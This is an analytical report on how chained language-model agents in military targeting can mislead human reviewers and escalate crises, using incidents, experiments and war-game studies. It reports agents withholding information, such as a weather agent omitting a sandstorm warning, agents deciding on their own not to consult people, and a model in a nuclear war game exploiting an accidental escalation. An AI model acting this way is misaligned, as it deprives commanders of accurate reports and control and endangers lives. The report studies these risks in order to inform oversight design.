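| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting differently from its own reasoning | A weather agent finds a sandstorm warning and leaves it out of its summary |
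| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly | A reviewing agent confirms a grid reference by rereading the message that contained it |

The categories are more useful than the proportions because, as *Maat* (2026) points out, the percentages changed between revisions. The collection also comes from agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents that keep their information private fail in additional ways. For example, one agent may have a capability that the others never discover. That would be a particular risk in a coalition, where national systems have to keep secrets from one another.

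Incorrect checking looks especially harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini-3-Flash, 66% of failed runs contained an incorrect check, compared with 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. A run can succeed despite an incorrect check, but a record that an agent "verified" something is weak evidence that it is true.

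*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures on forecasting questions that would be hard to spot from the final answer. In the first, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In the second, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and the pressure to agree eliminated a minority view that was correct. A commander who read only the final forecast would see agreement and have no way of knowing that one agent had been right. These are single cases, so they don't show how often either failure occurs.

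### False corroboration

People reasonably trust a claim more when several sources support it. *Bayes' rule* can be used to calculate how much more they should trust it, and how wrong the result can be if the sources aren't independent. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a missile launcher is hidden in a wood, which is odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then receives a report that the launcher is there. If such a report is four times as likely when the launcher is present as when it is absent, it has a *likelihood ratio* of 4. To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds by that ratio.

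| Evidence | Odds that the launcher is there | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three reports from one image | 4 to 9 | 31% |

In the last row, a vision model might label a drone image "launcher". A language model puts the label into an intelligence summary, and a second agent reads the summary and adds a launcher to the common operating picture. The orchestrator then finds three reports in three places. If it treats them as independent, it will put the probability of a launcher at 88%, although the evidence supports only 31%. Checking each model for faults would find nothing, because every model has passed on its input faithfully.

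A second look at the same image can add information, but usually less than a new source would. Suppose another vision model agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right, and 60% of the time when the first is wrong. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. That raises the probability from 31% to 40%, whereas an independent report would have raised it to 64%. To do this calculation properly, a headquarters would need to know how often the two models make the same mistake, which it can't work out from their separate accuracy scores.

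Intelligence officers call this problem *circular reporting*, in which a claim comes back by another route and appears to confirm itself. A closely related failure occurred before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found in its *Report to the President* (2005) that the judgement that Iraq had mobile biological weapons facilities rested almost exclusively on one human source, codenamed Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed almost 100 reports from him. The commission concluded that he was a fabricator, so the number of reports had given a false impression of evidence.

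Language models could make circular reporting faster and harder to recognise. An analyst who sees the same odd phrase in two reports may suspect that one copied the other, but a language model rewrites the phrase each time. An agent's memory can also cause circular reporting. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents can store early errors as assumptions and later mistake them for corroboration. In the port plan, the inference that the launchers would be on the east bank by day 3 went into memory without its sources. An agent that finds it the next day could count it as a second report supporting the same inference.

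Li and colleagues argue that systems should check whether sources are independent before giving weight to their agreement. They are surely right, but this check requires a record of where each claim came from. A simple program can count all three reports about the launcher as one if they carry the identifier of the same drone image. If the summaries dropped the identifier, even a careful analyst may be unable to tell that the reports share a source.

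### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also agree on something false without exchanging a message. A *correlated error* is the same mistake that several models make because they share data, training or sources. For example, if two companies train their models on the same photographs, and most of the launchers in those photographs stand next to trees, both models might mistake a crane truck at the edge of a forest for a launcher.

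Multiple-choice tests make it easy to measure how often models make the same mistake, because each question has several wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. Each question had nine wrong answers. If the models had picked among those at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between about 23% and 100%, with every model picking the same wrong answer on some questions.

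*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at larger collections, including one of 349 models. Pairs of models agreed substantially even when both were wrong, and more so when they had characteristics in common. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Using a model from a different supplier therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. An armed force that buys only the best models may get fewer errors, but its models are more likely to share those that remain.

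Shared errors can make a majority vote among models less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. Some of the gap may come from weak models outvoting strong ones, which can happen even when errors are independent. Whatever the cause, the vote was wrong on about 16% of the questions, and a display that showed only the winning answer would not have indicated which ones.

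None of these tests involved classifying targets or merging intelligence reports, and military models may share more or fewer errors than the tested models did. The results still suggest that a radar return or a patrol's report is a better check on a model's reading of a photograph than a second language model that reads the first one's summary. The radar return or patrol's report doesn't depend on how the first model was trained, so it is much more likely to contradict a misreading.

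### USS Vincennes, 1988

Armed forces had trouble with shared information long before language models. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry. Its report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), compared the crew's recollections with the ship's recorded data. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them and gaining speed, but the recordings showed that it was climbing.

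One possible reason is that a track number was reused. The American ships shared numbered radar tracks over a data link. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while another ship, USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. When the system matched both tracks to the same aircraft, it kept 4131, and 4474 was then assigned to a US Navy plane well away from the fight. Later analysts have suggested that when the captain asked what 4474 was doing, someone looked up that number and accurately reported the descent of the Navy plane instead of checking the airliner.

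The inquiry put more weight on stress and on the crew, who expected an attack and unconsciously made the data fit that expectation. It also examined a second mix-up, in which an operator linked the airliner to a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He may have left his equipment pointed at the airfield where the flight began, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a reply from a plane on the ground.

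If these explanations are right, at least some of the data were accurate but belonged to another aircraft. A fixed message format ensures that both ends read the same track number, but they may still apply it to different aircraft. The same error can occur among connected models whenever one merges two records or renames an object while others still use the old name. The captain also couldn't tell from his main display whether a contact was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended in his endorsement of the report that the Navy look into adding this information to the display.

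The case can't show how a language model would have handled the change, because the ship's software followed fixed rules and people passed on the false reports by voice. A language model might have noticed that 4474 had jumped across the map, or it might have written a smooth summary that hid the jump. One disputed explanation of one disaster also isn't enough to estimate how often such mix-ups happen.

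### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both of its crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the ministry's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of the way the aircraft was flying. The inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad. They covered many such missiles from around the world, when the battery only needed to recognise those that Iraq might have.

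Other information could have contradicted the label, but none of it reached the crew. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, probably had a fault. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited the crew's access to the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. Missiles don't reply to identification requests, so the lack of a reply from the Tornado could look like further evidence for the false label, although it would have been strong evidence only if friendly transponders always worked.

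In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published the summary of its *Task Force on Patriot System Performance*. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, and the task force estimated that this gave Patriots millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With so many opportunities, even a very rare failure would cause deaths. If a system misjudged one observation in a million, three million observations would produce about three mistakes, but a test with a few hundred aircraft would probably find none.

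The task force also found that people tended to assume air-defence systems routinely shared data and matched their tracks, although the systems were still far from doing so. The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. That made some sense against a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

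The shootdowns show that a wrong label can get past several safeguards if each depends on information that doesn't arrive. They can't provide an error rate for language models, which work very differently from the Patriot's classifier. The Patriot used explicit criteria, so investigators could read them and identify which were too broad. If a language model had labeled the Tornado a missile, investigators would have had no such criteria to correct, and any explanation the model gave might not have been the real reason for the label.

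## What a human reviewer can see and correct in the time available

Having people in charge of the decision to fire did little to protect the Tornado from the Patriot battery. Richard and colleagues draw on decades of research into how people supervise machines to set out what effective supervision requires. Essentially, a supervisor needs an accurate idea of what the system is doing, the authority to intervene, enough time to act before the harm happens, and a manageable number of things to watch. These requirements were written for people supervising whole systems, but someone checking a single handoff needs the same things.

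### Knowing what the system is doing

A reviewer has to know what the system is doing now, what it will probably do next and which tasks it does badly. Knowing which tasks it does badly shows the reviewer where to look. For example, an analyst who knows that a vision model confuses crane trucks with launchers in poor light can start with the pictures taken at dusk.

Exchanges between models can make this knowledge outdated. A planner who knows the strike subagent well may not know that it has been taking its dates from a new agent since last week. Richard and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a system reorders priorities across several headquarters as the situation changes. Suppose the drone due to photograph the missile battery at the port goes to the bridge instead. The system may have received a report that the bridge is damaged, or it may have misread the commander's order to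 "secure the crossing". The new tasking looks the same either way, and subordinate headquarters may already be acting on it.

Showing the reviewer more information partly helps. Richard and colleagues cite research which found that displays explaining what automation is doing tend to improve people's awareness and performance. But some of these displays also add to mental load, and explanations that are hard to follow can make people rely on the machine even more. Reading the reasoning of four agents also leaves a reviewer less time to examine the photograph.

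In the same body of research, more automation improved routine performance and often lowered workload, but it also made people worse at recovering when the automation failed. They had been watching the work instead of doing it, so they first had to reconstruct what had happened. A logistics officer who got the fuel date for the port plan from an agent would have to find out what the date depended on, which an officer who had calculated it would already know.

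### Authority to correct an error

A reviewer who finds an error has to be able to reject the output and get the error corrected everywhere it has spread. Suppose an analyst deletes a false "launcher" label after a language model has used it in an intelligence summary. The launcher still appears in the summary, on the common operating picture and in the strike plan. Someone with authority over each record has to correct it, and in a coalition that could be an officer in another country's army. CSIS doesn't say whether rejecting a label in Maven also withdraws the outputs that other models have based on it.

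A reviewer's formal authority to reject recommendations can be hard to use. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official says that about two weeks into a conflict, forces are getting through their prepared target list and commanders want to know how fast staff can generate more. This is one person's account, but it is plausible. Under that pressure, a junior reviewer who sends back one recommendation in five is holding up what the headquarters most wants. The commander has good reasons to value those rejections, including possible legal liability for a bad strike, but a headquarters that measures only how many targets its staff generate gives the reviewer little credit for them.

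### The time budget

CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each, which seems enough for a final decision. But if each target rested on 50 intermediate outputs, such as labels, summaries and estimated positions, and they reviewed every one, they would have about 35 seconds for each output.

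The numbers of reviewers and outputs are illustrative, although twenty reviewers is roughly the size of the 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell in the exercises with Maven. Other figures from the war change the result considerably. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day, and cite the book *Project Maven* for the claim that the program has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

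| Targets in a day | Reviewers | Time per target | Time per output (50 per target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1, for 24 hours | 86 seconds | Under 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20, for 24 hours | 29 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20, for 8 hours each | Just under 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 340 | 20, for 24 hours | 85 minutes | 102 seconds |
| 5,000 | 20, for 24 hours | Just under 6 minutes | 7 seconds |

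The real review time per target could have been much longer or shorter than any figure in the table, because the number of strikes does not show how much work reviewers had. Planners may have examined many of the first day's targets months before the war, and one target can take several strikes. Reviewers also spend time on candidates that nobody attacks. The same uncertainty applies to the strike on an Iranian school that became the subject of a US investigation.

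Stanley told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but he gave no review times. The "seconds" probably refer to one step, because he also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours. If the whole process from detection to order took seconds, nobody could have checked 50 outputs along the way.

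If the twenty reviewers checked only five of the 50 outputs behind each target, they would have nearly six minutes per output, enough to open a photograph and compare it with its label. But the errors they found would depend on who or what picked the five. A model that picked the outputs it was least sure of would leave out any errors it had made confidently.

### A manageable load

In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system continuously reassigns tasks as the status of military units changes. The number of items each officer has to check depends on how fast the system produces them, regardless of how many officers there are. Officers therefore have the least time to check each item when the fighting is most intense. If half of the first day's 1,000 targets had arrived within six hours, the twenty reviewers would have had about 14 minutes for each of those, half the day's average.

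Richard and colleagues cite studies from 2007 to 2025 in which oversight got worse when one person had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The time available was consistently among the best predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than experience. Two 2026 studies of software and web agents suggest that people supervise selectively and use rules of thumb because they can't inspect everything while an agent is working. Vehicles and web agents differ from military handoffs, but there is little reason to expect people under fire to inspect more.

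Reviewing also gets duller as the system improves. With 50,000 outputs in a day, each of the twenty reviewers would check 2,500. If 3% were wrong, each reviewer would have 75 errors to find, which is probably enough to keep the reviewer alert. If 0.1% were wrong, there would be only two or three. People pay less attention to automation that is usually right, so they may be more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.

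A 99% approval rate could mean that the recommendations are excellent or that officers have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues suggest measuring how often people reject a recommendation and recording their reasons.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice despite having good evidence that it is reliable. Experiments with military tasks have found both.

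In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a middling background in AI and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to defer to it than none.

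However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, and these figures include both kinds of advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier sample, and this time they counted how often people switched to follow wrong advice. Cadets did so in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public in 9.0%. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets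 also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but being told this made almost no difference to the public group.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of rounds and the public in about 45%, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. These rates are probably too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice, or roughly 524 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer in such a round would count as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

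The researchers cautiously credit training for the cadets' lower rate of automation bias. But the cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the comparison group, and they took part three years later, when AI was more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't separate the effect of those three years from the effect of West Point. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

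The most realistic test is *Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), which used a replica of a military's AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. In experiments that the Australian Army Research Centre describes, AI advice made no detectable difference to decisions, apparently because people trusted what they could see for themselves.

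These results count against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a machine. But they may apply less to a reviewer at the end of a chain of models, who often can't see the original evidence and so has less to check the recommendation against. The aircraft experiments also gave people ten rounds of advice, about half of it wrong, which can't reproduce the boredom of working with a system that has been right all week. A fielded system should be right much more often, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

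The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, in which people accept wrong advice. People can also fail to act because the system gave no warning, which could easily happen when one model passes information to another. For example, if a weather agent leaves a sandstorm out of its summary, the reviewer has no false statement to reject.

### Lavender

People often cite Israel's Lavender system as an example of hurried review. *AI at War*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises an investigation by the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They reported that Lavender used behaviour, social networks and other data to rate how suspicious individuals were, and that it identified around 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war in Gaza. According to the investigation, people often approved its suggestions in under 20 seconds, despite a reported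 error rate of 10%.

At 20 seconds per person, one reviewer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer would be unlikely to catch such a mistake in 20 seconds.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement published by the *Guardian* in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE states the military's general principle that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. A commander who took 20 seconds could still satisfy that principle, because it doesn't specify how carefully the decision must be made.

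Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". Citing the *Washington Post*, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. But both accounts could be true. If commanders had already accepted some errors across the list, officers might approve individual names quickly because they thought the real decision had been made. In that case, the choice of confidence level would have mattered more than the review of any single name. Outsiders can't establish how long the reviews took without records of them.

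The reported speed is hard to reconcile with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli personnel were wary of the machine's advice. One possible reason for the difference is that taking part in an experiment is very different from working through a list of thousands of names during a war.

### Who decides when to consult a person

However much time reviewers have, they can check only what reaches them. Davidovic argues that an agent that decides when to consult a person has taken over part of that person's judgement. Designers of older systems settled this in advance, for example by requiring human input whenever the system's confidence fell below a set level. An agent that runs on a language model can decide case by case. In one of her examples, an agent has a record of tree shade changing the apparent colour of a certain vehicle in an earlier encounter, so it can continue despite lower confidence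 without asking anyone. An officer might have reached the same conclusion, or might have wondered whether this was a different vehicle, but the agent has already decided not to raise the doubt.

Under Davidovic's modest standard for human control, a person's judgement must be part of the explanation for what happened. She compares a commander who approves an agent's target with a prosecutor whose police officer passes on the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor formally decides to bring charges, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the wrongful charge. The comparison is good, though it also suggests a remedy, since a prosecutor who can demand the whole file and has time to read it is much harder to mislead.

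She also argues that people could not supervise the agents as they work, because nobody could follow so many decisions in real time without another AI tool to interpret them, and the person would then be judging the tool's account. That is right if supervision means following every decision, but it is less convincing against sampling, in which a person examines a few handoffs and looks at the original evidence for each.

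Fixed rules are a stronger reply, because an agent has no choice about consulting a person if an ordinary program forces it to. Davidovic points out that even when designers write down when to ask for human input, a language model may interpret the instruction. But designers can have an ordinary program apply the rule instead, and she recommends including parts that no language model interprets. For example, a program could hold back any strike recommendation whose newest image is more than six hours old until an officer authorises it. The program would read only the time on the image, so nothing the agent wrote could change the result.

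Such rules work best for facts that a program can read directly. A rule that requires consultation for any target near a school works only if the school has been identified as one. If a vision model has labelled it a warehouse, the program won't stop the recommendation.

Random selection avoids that problem. A program could send one handoff in twenty to a person, whatever the models had concluded. With 50,000 outputs a day, the twenty reviewers would receive 125 each and have 11 to 12 minutes for each one. They would miss most errors, because 95% of the handoffs would go unchecked, but they would learn which models make mistakes most often. Fixed rules can therefore replace much of the models' judgment about when to consult a person. Davidovic's argument still holds for doubts that only someone interpreting the evidence would notice.

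People without such agents also make mistakes under pressure. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes crew's mistake about the airliner as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. In their experiment, cadets were about as likely to change their answers after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI, so excessive trust isn't limited to advice from machines. Staff officers have always decided which doubts to take to a commander, and a tired officer may not mention the doubt that matters. A fair comparison would give the same reports and deadline to a staff with agents and a staff without them.

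Even if the agents did better in that comparison, this wouldn't fully answer Davidovic's point that people want human judgement in these decisions for different reasons. Someone who wants it for safety could reasonably prefer an agent that raises the right doubts more often than a tired officer does. But those who want a person to be able to explain why one building was hit and another spared would still object, because the commander may never have heard the doubt that would have changed the decision.

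## How unreviewed plans and fast exchanges can escalate a crisis

A strike on the wrong building kills people, and in a crisis between two states it can also provoke a response larger than the original mistake. Connected models could escalate such a crisis in three ways. A false warning can spread among several models on one side. A planning system can offer a commander mostly forceful options, or offer them too soon. And opposing systems can react to each other faster than people can intervene.

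There is no public record of connected military models escalating a real crisis. The evidence that they could comes from simple arithmetic, a stock market crash, and war games that researchers ran with language models.

### A false warning on one side

Suppose two states have missiles on either side of a border. In a photograph of an enemy base, one state's vision model mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher in firing position. Other models repeat the error until it looks corroborated, as with the launcher in the wood. A planning agent then recommends moving that state's own missiles out of their shelters.

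The danger grows once the commander acts on the false warning. The enemy sees the commander's missiles leaving their shelters and responds by moving its own launchers out. The first side's models then detect real launchers, which makes the original warning look correct. An analyst could have found the mistake by checking the first photograph, but would find nothing wrong with the new ones. Handoff review therefore helps most before the first side moves its missiles.

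The enemy also can't tell that the first move was a mistake. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a nuclear crisis game between language models that included this problem. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's chosen action with a more forceful one and told only that player about the change. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. Some models then took advantage of the impression an accident had made. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and treated this as an opportunity.

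### Plans that offer mostly force

Even a commander who is free to reject every option a planning system lists can easily overlook one it left out. If the system lists an air strike, a missile strike and a naval blockade, the blockade looks like the cautious choice. The commander might have preferred to ask the other government for an explanation, had that been on the list.

Timing can have the same effect. Agents can draft a strike plan in seconds from data the headquarters already holds, but a diplomatic option may need a call to the foreign ministry and an ally's consent. If those take a day and the commander has an hour to decide, only the strike plan will be ready, even if nobody prefers force.

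There is some evidence that a fixed list of options hides what a model would otherwise recommend. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy. On arms control, the models could recommend only that a state cooperate with an agreement or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions attached. Applying this finding to military planning systems is an inference, because armed forces don't publish the lists of options those systems generate.

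On questions about escalation, models rejected the listed options in 12 of 64 answers. Two experts compared all 40 alternatives from the sample with what the same models usually chose from the original list. For 28 of them, at least one expert judged that the alternative matched the usual choice. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. Adding options therefore doesn't always produce milder advice. Plan review can catch a gap in the list, but only if the officer asks what is missing as well as whether the listed options would work.

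### Opposing systems that react to each other

The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with equations in which each country arms in response to the other. A simpler model based on the same idea shows what happens when responses get faster. Suppose each side responds at 1.2 times the intensity of the other's last action. If the first side acts with an intensity of 1, the second responds with 1.2 and the first replies with 1.44. Each full exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.44.

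| Full exchanges | Intensity | Time with hourly exchanges | Time with one-minute exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Start | Start |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2 hours | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3 hours | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 6.2 | 5 hours | 5 minutes |

After the same number of exchanges, the intensity is the same at either speed, because the instability comes from both sides answering with more than they received. Faster exchanges take away the time in which a person could break the cycle. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to work out what is happening and reach someone who can stop it. In that time, ten one-minute exchanges would raise the intensity to about 38 times its starting level, while an hour-long exchange would still be under way.

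No real conflict would follow these numbers for long, because forces run out of weapons and governments run out of steps to take. Richardson's own equations included a restraining term for the burden of arms. But in the simple model, a crisis grows when the product of the two sides' multipliers is above 1. If one side answers at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, the product is 0.96 and the crisis slowly fades. One side can stop the growth alone, but only by answering every action with a weaker one, which a government under attack may find impossible.

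One side can also slow the cycle on its own. If it holds every response for half an hour, each exchange takes at least half an hour, however fast the other side's machines are. This works only while the other side waits for a response before acting again, and a government that expects to lose its missiles during the half hour has a strong reason not to wait.

A crisis can grow even if neither side is aggressive. Suppose each side wants to match the other's last action exactly but overestimates its intensity by 20%. Each then responds at 1.2 times the real intensity, so the table applies here too. False reports can therefore keep the cycle going as well as start it.

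In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva describe how two states' cyber agents could enter such a cycle. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get through defences faster, and the defending agent might learn that active defence works better than passive defence. In terms of the reaction model, both agents would have learned to raise their multipliers. Each would be pursuing its assigned goal, and the result could be a spiral of cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

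The scenario is hypothetical, but cyber operations seem a likely place for such a cycle to appear first, because an agent can act there without waiting for aircraft or ships to move. According to the SIPRI essay, human oversight and rules for managing escalation could prevent such a cycle.

The essay argues more broadly that safe agents can still interact dangerously. They may fail to coordinate, they may have conflicting goals, or a group may develop behaviour that none of its members shows alone. Developers mostly evaluate their own agents one at a time, and no framework requires different companies to test theirs together. The SIPRI essay proposes neutral test environments where agents from several developers could interact. This seems workable for commercial agents but much harder for opposing armed forces, which would be reluctant to show each other the cyber agents they intend to use.

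Rickli and Knappe, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, explain why states may automate their responses despite this danger. Defences that adjust at human speed struggle against attacks at machine speed, so defenders have a reason to automate too. Governments also fear that rivals will adopt agents first, which encourages them to put speed ahead of safety. Rickli and Knappe think that shorter decision times combined with less human control would damage strategic stability, the condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first.

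They are less certain about who would benefit. Cyber agents might favour the attacker or the defender, and states that adopt agents a little later might do better by learning from the first adopters' mistakes. Their paper is forward-looking and draws partly on commercial agents and simulations, so it gives reasons to expect these pressures but does not measure them.

### The 2010 flash crash

Both the SIPRI essay and Rickli and Knappe's paper compare interacting agents to the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. The SIPRI essay says that the crash lasted 15 minutes and that escalating interactions between high-frequency trading programs contributed to it.

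Regulators found a loop much like the one in the reaction model. A large seller was using a program that set its selling pace by how much others were trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the affected contracts for five seconds, and their prices soon began to recover. US regulators later introduced automatic pauses, known as *circuit breakers*, for individual shares whose prices move too sharply.

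The crash suggests that automated military systems can produce a damaging cycle that nobody intended, and that a very short pause can sometimes break it. But a pause works in a market because the exchange can stop all the traders at once. Nobody has that authority over two opposing armed forces, and a force that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits.

The comparison with stock markets fails in other ways too. An exchange can pause trading based on the price, which everyone can see, but each side in a military crisis can only estimate what the other has done, and the other may be hiding it. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas share prices recovered within the day and the exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades.

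An armed force could still put a circuit breaker in its own system that calls in a person when an agent crosses a set threshold. AI companies already use this kind of safeguard, according to SIPRI. It would interrupt only one side's responses, and stopping both sides at once would take an agreement between their governments.

### Language models in the role of states

Researchers have studied escalation mainly by asking a language model to lead or advise a state. In each of the experiments below whose design is clear, one model decided for each state or answered questions alone, without exchanging warnings or plans with other models on its side. These experiments therefore can't show how a false warning spreads through a headquarters, but they do provide evidence about how readily language models recommend force and how they respond to an opponent.

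In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each country could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each game began with either no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack.

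The researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times, for a total of 150 games. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, so it took 30 peaceful steps to offset one nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

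After each day, GPT-3.5 summarized the consequences for all the countries. This was a handoff, since eight agents based their next actions on one model's account. But the summary worked like a referee's report, and the study didn't set out to measure what would happen if it was wrong.

These models are now old. The researchers' policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), also notes that the most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one without training from human feedback. The researchers did not consider it representative of models in everyday use.

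In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the game without an initial conflict to see whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They played ten games for each change, using Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate more readily than the original models.

| Setting | Average escalation score per country | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 6.37 | |
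| Less random output | 3.33 | 48% lower |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% lower |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear attacks fell from about six across the ten games to none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation in these games depends heavily on the instructions. But the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less, and the study didn't measure whether they achieved their other goals.

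Making a model's output less random can also make it less restrained, because if its most likely answer to a question is forceful, it will give that answer more often. In a chain of models, the de-escalation instruction might reach the orchestrator but not the subagent that writes the strike options, and nobody has tested whether the instruction would still work in such a chain.

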